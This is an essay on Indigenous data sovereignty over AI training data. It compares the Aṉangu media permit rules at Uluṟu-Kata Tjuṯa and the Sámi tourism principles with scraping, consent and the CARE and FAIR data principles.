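# Indigenous Authority over Cultural Material in AI Training Data: What Carries Over from Tourism

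## Cultural authority, training data and the question of transfer

Some Indigenous peoples control how outsiders enter their land, photograph it and portray their culture. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their cultures, want similar control over what goes into artificial intelligence (AI). Photographers need a permit to sell pictures of Uluṟu, the sandstone rock in central Australia that belongs to the Aṉangu people, and Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park's *Media Guidelines* apply even to old pictures and to ones shot from outside the park. But developers who train AI models on pictures, songs or speech from the web usually do so without asking permission.

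The Aṉangu are on both sides of this contrast. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reports 190 photos of Australian children in LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion images and captions that developers use to train image generators. The photos were included without the families' knowledge or consent. Captions identified some of the children as Aṉangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri, and one picture showed three young boys in traditional body paint. The researchers looked at fewer than 0.0001 percent of the set, or under 6,000 pictures, so 190 is a minimum.

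### Indigenous peoples and what they hold in common

No UN body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". *Who are Indigenous Peoples?* (2015), a factsheet from the United Nations Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, gives working criteria. The first is self-identification, which means that a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts that person as a member. The others are continuity with the society that lived in a place before colonists or settlers came, strong ties to a territory, separate social or political institutions, a distinct language and culture, a non-dominant position in the wider society, and the resolve to continue as a distinct people. Examples include the Lakota in the United States, the Maya in Guatemala, the Sámi of northern Europe and the Māori of New Zealand.

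According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study for the UN Human Rights Council, some states still deny the existence of Indigenous peoples by leaving them out of censuses and development plans. A developer who wanted to ask permission to use cultural material in such a country might find no official body to approach. But missing statistics do not necessarily mean that there is nobody to ask. Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly for fear of misuse, yet the Sámi there have their own parliament.

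Cultural material here means the language recordings, stories, songs, designs, images, art and recorded knowledge that come from an Indigenous people. Australians use a wider term, Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), which also covers ceremonies, sacred sites and ancestral remains. *Respecting and Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP)* (Fitch, Bender and Sawyer, 2025), a guide from the law firm Terri Janke and Company, includes in ICIP records that outsiders made, such as films, photographs, archives and databases. This matters for AI because missionaries, linguists and broadcasters made many of the older recordings that now exist in digital form.

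Much of this material has no individual owner. Fitch and colleagues explain that when someone tells a story that belongs to their community, the story remains the community's under its own protocols. Stories and designs are passed down through generations, so no living person made them, and the people who hold them now have duties to later generations. Australian courts have acknowledged that community members have obligations to protect such material. A singer who agrees to a recording may therefore be giving away something they had no right to give alone.

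A contemporary Indigenous painter owns the copyright in a painting like any other artist, but a clan design within it may belong to the clan. Both can therefore have rights in a single image file, though copyright law mostly protects only the painter.

### Article 31 and the force of a declaration

Indigenous peoples' claims over tourist images and over data both rest on Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007. Under the article, Indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, along with their intellectual property over these. Its second paragraph obliges states, together with Indigenous peoples, to take effective measures to recognise and protect the exercise of these rights. Neither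 paragraph mentions companies or data.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats a right to access and control data as implied in thirteen articles of the Declaration, including Article 31. It defines Indigenous data as information or knowledge, in any format, that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Applying the Declaration to a recorded song takes little interpretation, because the song is a traditional cultural expression whether it is on a tape or in a developer's files. Much more interpretation is needed for data that "may affect" a people, which could include almost any dataset about a region.

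The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly declaration, not a treaty that states ratify, and Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists it as non-binding. Scholars dispute how much legal weight it still carries. The legal scholar Rabiat Akande wrote in 2024 that questions remain about its force, partly because lawyers disagree on whether it has become customary international law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as obligatory). The international lawyer S. James Anaya, in *The Significance of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, replied that Akande had left out too much. The four states that voted against the Declaration, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had all endorsed it by 2010. Courts have invoked it, beginning with the Supreme Court of Belize, which ruled on Maya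 land rights five weeks after the General Assembly vote. Anaya also sees substantial authority for treating at least parts of it as customary law or general principles of law.

Anaya's case looks stronger on land than on culture. The essay cites three statutes as examples of state protection for Indigenous heritage and religion, but two of them, an Australian act of 1984 and an American one of 1994, predate the 2007 Declaration and so cannot be effects of it. They are still evidence of a wider movement, which is partly Anaya's point.

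The Declaration gains firmer legal force when a legislature writes it into domestic law. Canada passed a federal act to do this in 2021. Australia has agreed to the Declaration but, as Fitch and colleagues note, has not put it into Australian law. Legislatures can also repeal such acts. In December 2026, Powless (2026) reported in *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring* that British Columbia's new government had asked the Supreme Court of Canada to postpone a major Indigenous rights case because the government plans to repeal the province's own Declaration act. In that case, the Gitxaala Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation had challenged an online system for registering mineral claims, relying partly on the act.

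### Free, prior and informed consent

The usual standard for respecting these rights is free, prior and informed consent. Article 31 does not mention it, but Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without such consent.

Fitch and colleagues define each part of "free, prior and informed consent". Consent is free if nobody applies pressure or manipulation, and prior if it comes before any activity begins. It is informed if people know all the ways others might use their material and how those uses might affect them. Each new use needs a new agreement. In one of their examples, an artist agrees to make a work for a company's event but does not want it on the company's website. Staff tell her, falsely, that her first permission covers the website too. Even if she gives in, she has not given free, prior and informed consent.

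That example comes close to what happens when an old recording ends up in a training set. A linguist who taped elders in 1975 could not have told them about AI models, so whatever they agreed to did not include training. The requirement that consent be informed raises a harder problem, which also applies to new recordings. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its users will do with it. If consent requires such a list, nobody can validly consent to general-purpose training. If a description of the kinds of use is enough, people can consent, but only to something vaguer than the standard seems meant to require.

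Withdrawing consent has limits even outside AI. Fitch and colleagues say that others should honour a change of mind where possible, but that it is usually too late once a research paper is published or an interview has aired. People have the right to hear this before they agree.

Governments also disagree with many Indigenous advocates about whether the standard includes a right to say no. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in December 2010, it said it understood these provisions to call for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. Many states have written neither version into law. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples cites Russia, where some large mining companies have voluntarily adopted consent policies while many smaller firms skip consultation altogether. In the rest of this discussion, consent includes the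 power to refuse, since it is hard to see what authority consent would give without it.

### From a recording to a model

A training corpus is the collection of text, audio or images an AI model learns from. A recording gets from the web into a model in roughly four steps.

First, a program collects the material by following links from page to page. It saves either copies or, as with LAION-5B, links and captions that let others download the pictures. Second, the developer filters the collection, for instance by dropping duplicates and broken files. Third, software turns everything into numbers: text becomes codes for short pieces of words, sound becomes measurements of brief slices of time, and pictures become values for each pixel.

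The fourth step is training proper, and it consists of prediction. A language model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next piece. A speech recogniser receives audio and predicts the transcript, while many image generators receive a captioned picture with random noise on top and estimate the noise. The training program measures the error and nudges the model weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so as to make the error a little smaller. In the simplest version,

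$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, x_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the handful of examples in that step, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size. The symbol $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the error fastest, which is why the program subtracts it.

This formula explains why nobody can remove a song from a finished model as they would delete a file. If the song changed the weights slightly at step 40,000, the program calculated every later change from those altered weights. Subtracting the song's contribution at the end therefore does not give the model that would have existed without it. The sure way to get that model is to train again on a corpus without the song, which is very expensive for a large model.

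Models can memorise parts of their training data, though they do not normally store all of it. Human Rights Watch says that models, including some trained on LAION-5B, can reproduce identical copies of training material. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, disputed that such models could reproduce personal data verbatim. Models are most likely to memorise items that occur many times in a corpus, so a famous artwork is probably more exposed than a family snapshot. But much of what is at stake does not involve exact copies. For example, an elder's pronunciation can help improve a speech recogniser that cannot play back the elder's voice.

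Scraping means automated copying from the web, usually without asking. A data licence is permission to use data on stated terms, which may limit the purpose and duration or require payment, while the holder keeps ownership. The terms of a licence are set before the data is used, whereas a scraper takes whatever a server sends, and any terms on the page matter only if someone enforces them later. Human Rights Watch found a picture in the LAION-5B dataset that came from a YouTube video its maker had set to "unlisted", even though YouTube's terms generally prohibit harvesting images of people's faces.

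Licensing does not guarantee Indigenous consent either. Whoever recorded a story generally owns the copyright in the recording, so a broadcaster or archive may be able to license it lawfully without telling the people whose story it is. A licence also loses much of its value if the same recording is free to scrape elsewhere.

### Six questions, each with two parts

To ask whether the authority that some peoples have over tourism "transfers" to training data is really to ask six things.

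1. Who decides? A park can have a board. A language may have speakers in several communities, or several countries, with no body above them.
2. What gives the power to exclude, meaning the practical or legal ability to keep someone from using a thing until they accept terms? It may be a gate or a land title, or, for data, a password, a contract or possession of the only copy.
3. What terms apply to those who get in, and do they cover later uses?
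4. Who controls portrayal? An owner can look at a photograph before publication. A model makes new images and sentences each time someone uses it.
5. Who is paid, and does the money reach the people as a whole or only the individual who sang or painted?
6. What follows a breach?

An element of authority transfers from tourism to training data if Indigenous peoples have something that serves the same function for data. Some elements may transfer without others. For example, a people might have a clear decision-maker but no way to exclude anyone.

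Each question also has a moral part, whether the right extends to data, and a practical part, whether the means of enforcing that right extends too. People who argue about AI and Indigenous culture often answer one part and assume they have settled the other.

The main moral objection to extending this authority to training data is that looking and learning need no permission. A visitor who studies Aboriginal painting in a museum and paints differently afterwards needs no permit, and developers can say that training is more like this than like selling a photograph. A right over words or broad styles would also restrict many people, including members of the community who live elsewhere. However, the rule at Uluṟu already separates private pictures from commercial or public ones, and a company that trains a product is not acting as a private visitor. The rule also applies whether or not anyone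 has entered the park. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway told a United Nations panel on AI that Indigenous control of data extends the right to self-determination. The objection seems much weaker for recordings and for restricted or sacred material than for vocabulary and general facts.

Most of the difficulty is practical. At the same panel, Australia's representative said that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about their cultures and languages, including in AI. That is about as strong a statement of the right as an advocate could ask for, but Australia has not written the Declaration into its law. The permit at Uluṟu works because the Aṉangu hold title to the land and a federal environmental statute backs the park's rules. It would work even if Article 31 did not exist. A song on a public website has neither kind of support.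 After the complaints about children's photos, LAION removed some of them from its dataset, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that September, but the removal did not change the models already trained on them.

A community can also enforce its authority where the law recognises no collective right. If it keeps the only copies of its recordings on its own server, it can refuse a developer access or charge for it, regardless of who legally owns the songs.

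## How Indigenous tourism controls access and images

The media rules at Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park cover most of what advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty want to control in data: who may make a copy, what they may use it for and for how long, and whether they may pass it on. The documents behind the rules are public, from the management plan to the standard permit conditions, so readers can check which rules a ranger could enforce and which are only requests.

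### Who owns the land and who decides

The Aṉangu received legal title to the park in 1985, but only on condition that they lease it back to the government. According to the Director of National Parks' *Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park Management Plan 2021* (2021), the Central Land Council, a statutory body that represents Aboriginal people in central Australia, lodged a claim in 1979 over an area that included the park. The Aboriginal Land Commissioner did not recommend granting the park, because the land had stopped being claimable when the government declared it a national park. In 1983 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that the government would return the park anyway. The lease runs until October 2084.

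The lease obliges the Director of National Parks, the federal official who runs the park, to protect the owners' interests and culture. If a new law about the park conflicts with the lease and substantially harms the owners' position in running the park, the lease is breached, and the owners can move to end it on 18 months' notice after negotiating in good faith. In April 2026 the owners and the government agreed on new terms that include further cultural protections, compulsory cultural training for park staff and a larger share of revenue for the owners, according to Advoc8's *Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa Lease Update Strengthens Joint Management and Doubles Revenue for Aṉangu* (2026).

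Several bodies then share the decisions:

- The **Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa Aboriginal Land Trust**, made up of the traditional owners, holds the title.
- The **Board of Management** prepares the management plan with the Director and approves anything out of the ordinary. When the 2021 plan came out, eight of its twelve members were Aṉangu. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Regulations 2000* (2024), the federal rules for such parks as they stood in October 2024, a meeting can go ahead only if most of the members present are the traditional owners' nominees. At least one other member must be there too.
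- The **Director of National Parks** issues permits, usually through staff of Parks Australia, the federal parks agency.
- The **Media Working Group** gives cultural advice on filming and photography. Its members are Aṉangu, Parks Australia staff, a Central Land Council representative and outside experts, and it meets four times a year.
- The **Media Office**, staffed by Parks Australia, handles applications and looks at the pictures.

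The management plan treats permits for regular activities as routine, so the Director or a delegate can decide them. New types of commercial activity need the Board's approval. The Aṉangu help write the rules and have a majority on the Board, while public servants apply the rules to ordinary photographers.

### One photographer's permit

Suppose a photographer wants to spend two days in Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park and sell prints of the rock. Under the park's guidelines, she applies online and the Media Office reviews her application, which can take up to 14 days. A larger shoot, such as several days with a crew and props, needs a licence instead, which can take 28 days. She pays $20 a day, or $40 in total, and the park keeps the fee even if it rejects her application. A film-maker would pay $250 a day.

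She then completes an online induction and watches a briefing video about the park, its culture and how to frame her shots. The Media Office makes a recommendation, and the Director or a delegate issues the permit.

A photographer with a permit can work alone in Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park if she has sent the Media Office her itinerary. Film crews may have to bring a Media Officer, and larger projects may need Aṉangu supervisors, whom the crew pays directly. Under the Director of National Parks' standard permit conditions, the photographer may photograph only the places named in her application, unless the Director approves others. She must carry the permit, keep to the public areas and get written consent from any Aboriginal person she photographs.

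The pictures then go back to the Media Office, which must approve them before she can use them. Approval lasts ten years and covers only the purpose on the permit. If she applied to sell prints and later wants to put a picture on a book cover, she has to apply to add that use. She cannot pass a picture on to a magazine, because the magazine needs its own permit. The park can also revoke the permit if she breaks the conditions or if an Aṉangu person in one of the pictures has died.

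The system has two variations. Someone who already has pictures of the park, or wants to use another person's, skips the induction but still submits each picture for approval. A local professional or frequent visitor can instead apply for an accredited licence, which requires an interview, a training session and an assessment by the Media Working Group. The holder can then publish pictures for five years without prior approval, though the Media Office does random checks. This licence relies on trust in a person rather than approval of individual pictures, which suggests that the park does not see checking every image as essential.

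Reviewing images takes staff time, which limits the scheme. The park can accompany only a limited number of crews each month and does not guarantee dates. This is workable for a national park but would be much harder for anyone trying to approve billions of pictures one at a time.

If the park refuses a photographer a permit, she also has some protection. Under the regulations, she has 21 days to ask the Director to reconsider, the Director has a month to answer, and after that she can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Organisations can also challenge a decision if it concerns something within their stated purposes. Ayers Rock Resort, the hotel complex next to the park, is therefore a little misleading when it tells visitors that permits are at the park's "sole discretion".

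### What the pictures may show

Most of the restrictions on content concern how much detail an image shows. Under Tjukurpa, the body of law, religion and history that governs Aṉangu life, parts of the rock hold stories that only certain people may know. The park's website compares these features to scripture that should be seen only in place and only by people entitled to see it. By this reasoning, a wide view of the rock is usually harmless, but a sharp close-up can reveal restricted knowledge.

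Under the guidelines, a picture of Kata Tjuṯa, the group of domes west of Uluṟu, must include three complete domes if taken from the sunset viewing area and five if taken from the dune viewing area. Pictures of Waḻpa Gorge must show both sides. Nobody may film or photograph along the Valley of the Winds walk. The north-east face of Uluṟu, the one most visible from the resort, is generally off limits, and any picture showing it must go to the Media Office before commercial use. Photographing rock art requires specific approval, consultation with Aṉangu and an Aṉangu escort.

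The same reasoning applies to technology. The guidelines generally do not allow virtual reality or 360-degree photography because these give "extraordinary access" to sensitive detail. The Media Working Group or the Board decides on exceptions and on any new way of capturing images that the guidelines do not cover. Parks Australia approves drones only in exceptional circumstances and after consulting the Central Land Council. A Media Officer must be present for livestreaming, presumably because nobody can review live footage in advance.

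The clause on new technology matters most for AI. It requires people to ask permission first and names who can give it, so it does not have to list every device. Scraping, by default, takes material without asking.

Other rules deal with portrayal rather than secrecy. Images must be true to life, and photographers should consult the Media Office before altering one, partly because an edit might draw attention to a sensitive site. Users should write "Uluṟu", not "Ayers Rock". The park issues no permits for advertising most products, including cars, fashion and insurance, or for promoting religious or political causes. Since the Board closed the climb to the summit in October 2019, the park also asks people not to use old pictures of climbers. The owners thus applied a new rule to existing images, and a people that changed its mind about a recording would need to be able to do the same.

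The guidelines extend to paintings, drawings and any other "likeness" of the park, whether true to life or not. Under that wording, a company would need a permit to use an image generator to make a picture of Uluṟu for an advertisement. The law may not support such a broad claim.

### What the law enforces

Two federal regulations provide most of the control. Regulation 12.24 makes it an offence to capture an image or record a sound "in or of" a federal reserve in breach of a prohibition the Director has published. The word "of" means the rule can apply to someone standing outside the boundary. The maximum penalty is 50 penalty units, a unit being a sum that the government adjusts from time to time. Australian Photography (2013) put the maximum for taking a picture in a restricted reserve at $8,500, and the unit has gone up since. Rangers can also demand every copy of the image or recording,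 and the camera.

Regulation 12.38 prohibits using a captured image of a reserve for commercial gain unless a permit or another exception applies. The maximum penalty is 30 penalty units. The rule expressly includes pictures taken lawfully and with no commercial purpose, so a tourist who sells a holiday photo years later can be in breach.

This second rule is the closest the scheme comes to a rule about training data. It separates access from use, so a person can have a copy legally and still need permission to make money from it. Read literally, it might apply to a company that trains a paid image generator on photographs of Uluṟu. But the regulation was written with postcards and advertisements in mind, and a court could easily decide that it does not cover training. It seems even less likely to cover a generated picture, which nobody "captured".

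The guidelines are broader than these two regulations because their permit rule also covers unpaid public use, including individuals' posts on public social media accounts. Regulation 12.38 covers only commercial gain and 12.24 covers only taking the picture, so neither obviously makes it an offence to post an allowed photograph publicly for no money.

Private visitors, who need no permit, are in a similar position. In *Information about film and photography at Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park*, Parks Australia only asks them not to photograph the sensitive sites, but the park's website has also described photographs of those places as "prohibited". The difference matters legally because 12.24 applies only where the Director has published a formal prohibition or restriction.

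A permit holder has clearer duties, since the first permit condition requires compliance with the guidelines. This turns many of the guidelines' requests into obligations. But "must" in the conditions means only that the holder must take all reasonable steps. The specific condition on approval before use covers only four cases (advertising or promotion, the north-east face, rock art, and pictures of Aṉangu), whereas the guidelines require approval for every image. A lawyer for the park would point to the general duty to follow the guidelines, while a lawyer for the photographer would argue that the specific condition shows what the permit requires. The conditions also cite the guidelines by the title of an earlier version, though another condition covers anything the Director issues.

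Parks Australia seldom seems to go that far. The management plan records that staff have dealt with minor breaches through education or cautions, with infringement notices or court action in some cases. Its examples of past breaches include walking off the track and entering sacred sites, but none involves publishing photographs.

A 2025 dispute better illustrates how image enforcement works. *Tourists claim they were threatened with fines for snapping images* (Mathieson, 2025) reports on Britt and Tim Cromie, an Australian couple who had posted videos of their trip. After applying for a media permit, they received a detailed review of their footage and a list of about 20 offences that could lead to fines. They said they had to edit or delete 16 videos and posts to avoid the fines, and they did so. Parks Australia denied fining people and said it "simply requested" that they remove sensitive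 material. Both accounts could be true, since a request sent with a list of finable offences can feel like a threat.

The park noticed the Cromies because they applied, and they took the posts down partly out of respect for the owners. Someone who never applied, or who lived abroad and had no plans to return, would have much less reason to cooperate. Rangers have a strong formal power to demand all copies, but it is hard to use against someone overseas, and harder still when the "copy" is a set of model weights.

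Companies that sell photographs do not fill this gap either. In 2019 Getty Images, one of the largest sellers of stock photographs, reminded its contributors that Australian parks require permits and told them that they were responsible for getting the permits themselves.

Photographers have objected to the rules for years. Ken Duncan, a landscape photographer who chaired a group called Arts Freedom Australia, complained that Australia must be the only country where you could get "a criminal record for taking a picture of a rock". Australian Photography judged this technically correct, though a person who pays an infringement notice avoids a conviction. The objection has some force. Nobody made Uluṟu, and the secrecy of certain sites does not explain why photographing a distant view at sunset needs a permit. Only a claim about money or portrayal can justify that requirement. In an earlier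 version of the rules, the Director of National Parks' *Guidelines for commercial image capture, use and commercial sound recording* (2009), the park called them a compromise between protecting Aṉangu culture and meeting visitors' requirements.

### Outside operators: Uluṟu and the Sámi homeland

At Uluṟu, the park can also control what tour companies tell visitors, which image rules alone do not cover. Companies need a permit to run tours, and the Director of National Parks charges an application fee of $100 to $1,500, depending on the permit's length and the number of trips. Under the management plan, guides must complete a course about the park before they lead tours, and operators must submit copies of their advertising. The Board can also reserve some kinds of business for enterprises that Aṉangu wholly or partly own, or that share benefits with them.

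The Sámi in Finland have tried to influence outside operators without requiring such a permit. In 2018 the Sámi Parliament in Finland adopted its *Principles for Responsible and Ethically Sustainable Sámi Tourism*, which are addressed mainly to visitors and to tourism companies outside the Sámi community. Their main aims are to end tourism that exploits Sámi culture and to stop tourism from spreading false information about the Sámi. They are also meant to protect the daily life of Sámi people who are not involved in tourism.

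The Sámi principles are more ambitious about portrayal than the Uluṟu guidelines, because they concern how anyone in the industry depicts a whole people, while the Aṉangu rules apply to pictures of one park. But the Parliament cannot control access. The Finnish state owns about nine-tenths of the land in the Sámi homeland, and a company can sell a "Lapland experience" with no Sámi involvement in a hotel well outside the homeland. Operators also don't need a permit that could be revoked if they ignore the principles.

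The Parliament is now developing a certificate, which would change the incentives somewhat. Operators who want to show customers that they behave well could apply for it, and the certifier could withhold it. It would not affect companies whose customers don't care, and it would work only if visitors recognised it and preferred certified firms. A certificate seems a more realistic model for AI than a park permit, since AI developers also work outside the community's territory. For the same reason, it would probably have little effect on developers whose customers don't care.

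International tourism rules are also non-binding. The Larrakia Declaration, adopted at a 2012 conference in Darwin and named after the Aboriginal people of that area, sets out principles for governments and the industry: respect for Indigenous culture and knowledge, protection of Indigenous lands, and fair partnerships that empower Indigenous people. In 2019 the World Tourism Organization, a UN agency, adopted recommendations on Indigenous tourism for governments, companies, guides and travellers. Neither document creates an offence or gives a community a way to stop a tour.

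Voluntary principles can become binding, though. The Uluṟu management plan is a legal instrument, and many of its provisions on commercial tourism reflect the Larrakia principles, so operators in the park must follow parts of the Declaration to get and keep a permit. The Northern Territory's protocols are more typical because they are only advisory. The park's guidelines refer film-makers to the Territory government's online toolkit for working with remote communities and to a 2009 guide by the lawyer Terri Janke on filming with Indigenous people. A film-maker who ignores either one breaks no rule unless a permit or contract requires compliance.

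### Telling the story and keeping some of it back

The owners of a story can control it by telling it themselves, as well as through rules for outsiders. In the management plan, Ken Wilson, an Aṉangu man, describes taking tourists out bush and hopes that young people will come too, to learn the stories and how to teach them to visitors.

The Cultural Centre in the park is the clearest example of choosing what to hold back. Visitors can learn about Tjukurpa inside, but they may film and photograph only the outside. The guidelines cite the privacy of the Aṉangu and their cultural and intellectual property, and add that the Aṉangu prefer people to hear the stories in person. The rule keeps the stories tied to the place and to the people responsible for telling them. It isn't meant to keep them secret, since everything on display is already open to the public.

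The neighbouring resort runs a commercial night show, Wintjiri Wiru, which uses drones, light and sound to tell part of the Mala story. The Aṉangu hold this story from Kaltukatjara, a community to the west, to Uluṟu. The resort is otherwise a no-drone zone, but its owner can make exceptions. The 2021 management plan lists that owner as the Indigenous Land and Sea Corporation. The resort is Indigenous-owned only in a loose sense, because the corporation is a federal body that serves Indigenous Australians in general and does not belong to the Aṉangu.

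Ayers Rock Resort controls images of its Wintjiri Wiru show by supplying the press with approved pictures through its own portal and escorting anyone who films on its property. It also requires promotional material to carry a credit line naming the Aṉangu as holders of the story. But the resort's *Wintjiri Wiru Uluru Song Line* credits copyright in the images to Voyages Indigenous Tourism Australia, the company that runs the resort. Under copyright law, an AI developer that wanted to license those pictures would therefore go to the company rather than to the Aṉangu.

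### Land, presence and goodwill

Sorting the controls by what they depend on gives a less impressive picture than the guidelines alone.

| Control | Depends on | Still works once a copy has left? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the park or a site | Land | No |
| Permits for tours, guides and film crews | Land | Only through the threat of losing access |
| Escorts, and the ban on filming in the Cultural Centre | Presence | No, but they limit what leaves |
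| Ban on commercial use of images without a permit | Land, through federal regulation | In law, yes; in practice, against people the park can find |
| Ten-year limit, stated purpose, no passing on | A permit, and so land | Against the permit holder |
| Private visitors avoiding sensitive sites, where the Director has published no prohibition | Goodwill | No |
| Permits for unpaid public posts | Mostly goodwill | Only if people comply |
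| Sámi principles, Larrakia Declaration, UN recommendations | Goodwill, unless a permit or contract adopts them | Only if people comply |

Control through land is the strongest and most direct kind. On 28 August 2026 Parks Australia closed Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park for five hours for the funeral of a senior Aṉangu woman, so nobody had to persuade tourists individually to stay away.

The ban on selling images is harder to classify because it applies even outside the park, as a right over the image itself would. The offence protects pictures of a place, however, and covers federal reserves in general, including any with no Indigenous owners. The Aṉangu have a say in its use because of their title to that place, which gave them the lease and, with it, a majority on the Board that decides how the park uses the federal power.

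Hosts who are present can limit how much visitors copy. A guide can stop talking, and a Media Officer can ask someone to lower a camera. These controls depend little on law, and communities can use them even where the state has not returned their land, as long as they run the place where visitors hear the story. But the controls end with the visit. If a visitor secretly records a talk in the Cultural Centre and uploads it, the rule against filming does not control how others use the recording.

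Photography rules depend more on goodwill than on penalties. Most tourists have no permit and nobody inspects their phones, so the rules work mainly because people read the signs and choose to follow them. The Cromies complained that the signs weren't clear enough, but they didn't dispute the Aṉangu's right to ask. This goodwill depends on people knowing that a rule exists. A visitor at Uluṟu passes signs and maps on the way to the rock, but a program that collects pictures from the web usually receives only the picture, with nothing to show that its owners had set any terms.

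## What the CARE principles ask of people who use data

The CARE principles are the best-known attempt to set terms for Indigenous data that other people already hold. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Unlike the permit rules at Uluṟu, the principles apply wherever the data is, but they have no rangers or permit office to enforce them. *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), a short document from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, lists three sub-principles under each heading. The Alliance is an international network that campaigns for Indigenous data sovereignty.

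According to *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), the principles began at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, where Indigenous and allied researchers compared existing sets of rules for data. They felt that the mainstream rules already covered the data itself, such as its format and labelling, so they concentrated on the people whom data concerns and the purposes it serves. Indigenous leaders, scholars and members of national networks then commented on a draft. The paper names machine learning among the developments that worry Indigenous communities, but companies that train AI models were not the main audience. It describes the principles as suited to research, government and institutional settings.

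### The principles applied to a training corpus

None of the twelve sub-principles mentions AI, so applying them to a developer takes some interpretation. For example, a company might plan to build a speech recogniser for an Indigenous language by licensing 200 hours of old recordings from a university archive and scraping more speech from a community radio station's website.

Under the principle of collective benefit, any value created from Indigenous data should benefit Indigenous communities equitably and further their own aspirations. Governments and institutions must also support communities in using the data themselves, and data should help communities plan services and examine outside policies that affect them. This last point matters more for government statistics than for speech. The first two requirements would oblige the company to share some of what it gains and probably to give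 the community the cleaned recordings and transcripts. Under the ethics principle, benefits and harms are assessed from the perspective of the people concerned, so the company could not decide for itself that a free copy of the recogniser is benefit enough.

Authority to control includes collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, which cover both the collection and the use of data. The company would therefore need agreement from the people as a whole and from the speakers or, presumably, their families. It breached this principle when it scraped the broadcasts without asking anyone. Its use of the archive recordings probably breaches the principle too, since the speakers agreed only to a linguist's project.

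Indigenous peoples also have the right to data that supports their own government, and to write the rules for Indigenous data and lead in its stewardship. Holding the tapes would not by itself entitle the university to license them. The 2020 paper is slightly weaker here than the 2019 document. Carroll and colleagues write that Indigenous peoples must determine the protocols, but only that they must be "actively involved" in stewardship decisions about data that others hold. A university could read "involved" as a duty to consult and then decide for itself.

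The responsibility principle requires much more than asking permission. People who use Indigenous data should build relationships of respect and reciprocity, as the people concerned define them, and publish evidence of how the use supports those people. A developer that keeps the contents of its corpora secret could hardly publish such evidence. Data users also have a duty to improve data skills in the community and help it develop its own data workforce and infrastructure, for example by training local transcribers and paying for a server. The third sub-principle, that "resources must be provided" to generate data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews, doesn't specify who must provide them.

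Under the Ethics principle, data should not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or depict them in terms of deficit, and the ethical process must include representatives of the relevant communities. Each record's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, should state where the data came from, why someone collected it and what limits apply to later uses. The company would have to keep these details with every recording through filtering and conversion. Training cannot carry them into the model weights, so any limits on use would have to apply to the whole model.

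Carroll and colleagues accept that one measure may serve a single CARE principle, but they require data governance as a whole to address all four. A developer that took recordings without consent would therefore not satisfy the principles by paying generously for them.

This is demanding but feasible for one language. It looks much harder for a general web corpus. The paper's definition of Indigenous data includes information about lands, skies and resources, and the paper counts more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures in over 90 countries. No developer could get consent for every web page the definition covers. Developers therefore seem to have good reason to begin with material whose origin is clear, such as language archives, song collections and community broadcasters. They have much less reason to ignore the principles altogether, since the difficulty comes largely from collecting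 everything first and sorting it later.

### Why CARE stands beside FAIR

The CARE principles are meant to complement FAIR, a 2016 set of principles for scientific data. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under FAIR, a dataset should have a permanent identifier and a good description, and computers should be able to retrieve it by a standard method, which may include a login. Its format should work with other data, and it should have a clear licence and a record of its origin.

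The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objected that FAIR deals with characteristics of data that make sharing easier but ignores "power differentials and historical contexts". For example, a museum could catalogue its recordings well and satisfy all the FAIR principles even if a collector had obtained those recordings under pressure in 1920.

However, closed datasets can also be FAIR, as *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) points out. A password-protected community archive with a good catalogue could meet both sets of principles. CARE conflicts directly with rules that require openness. *CARE principles and Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, guidance from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, acknowledges one such conflict: CARE gives Indigenous peoples the right to refuse publication, while the council's policy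 requires researchers to make data open within two years of collecting it. The guidance tells researchers to apply CARE carefully, together with the relevant data centre, but leaves open what happens if a people refuses and the two years run out.

A researcher working alone can usually assess a dataset against FAIR as a technical exercise, but assessing it against CARE requires talking to the people concerned. This is probably the bigger difference for AI developers, because they can use software to check the format of a billion files but still have to ask communities what they think of them. The good identifiers and standard formats that FAIR calls for also make data as much easier to scrape as to study.

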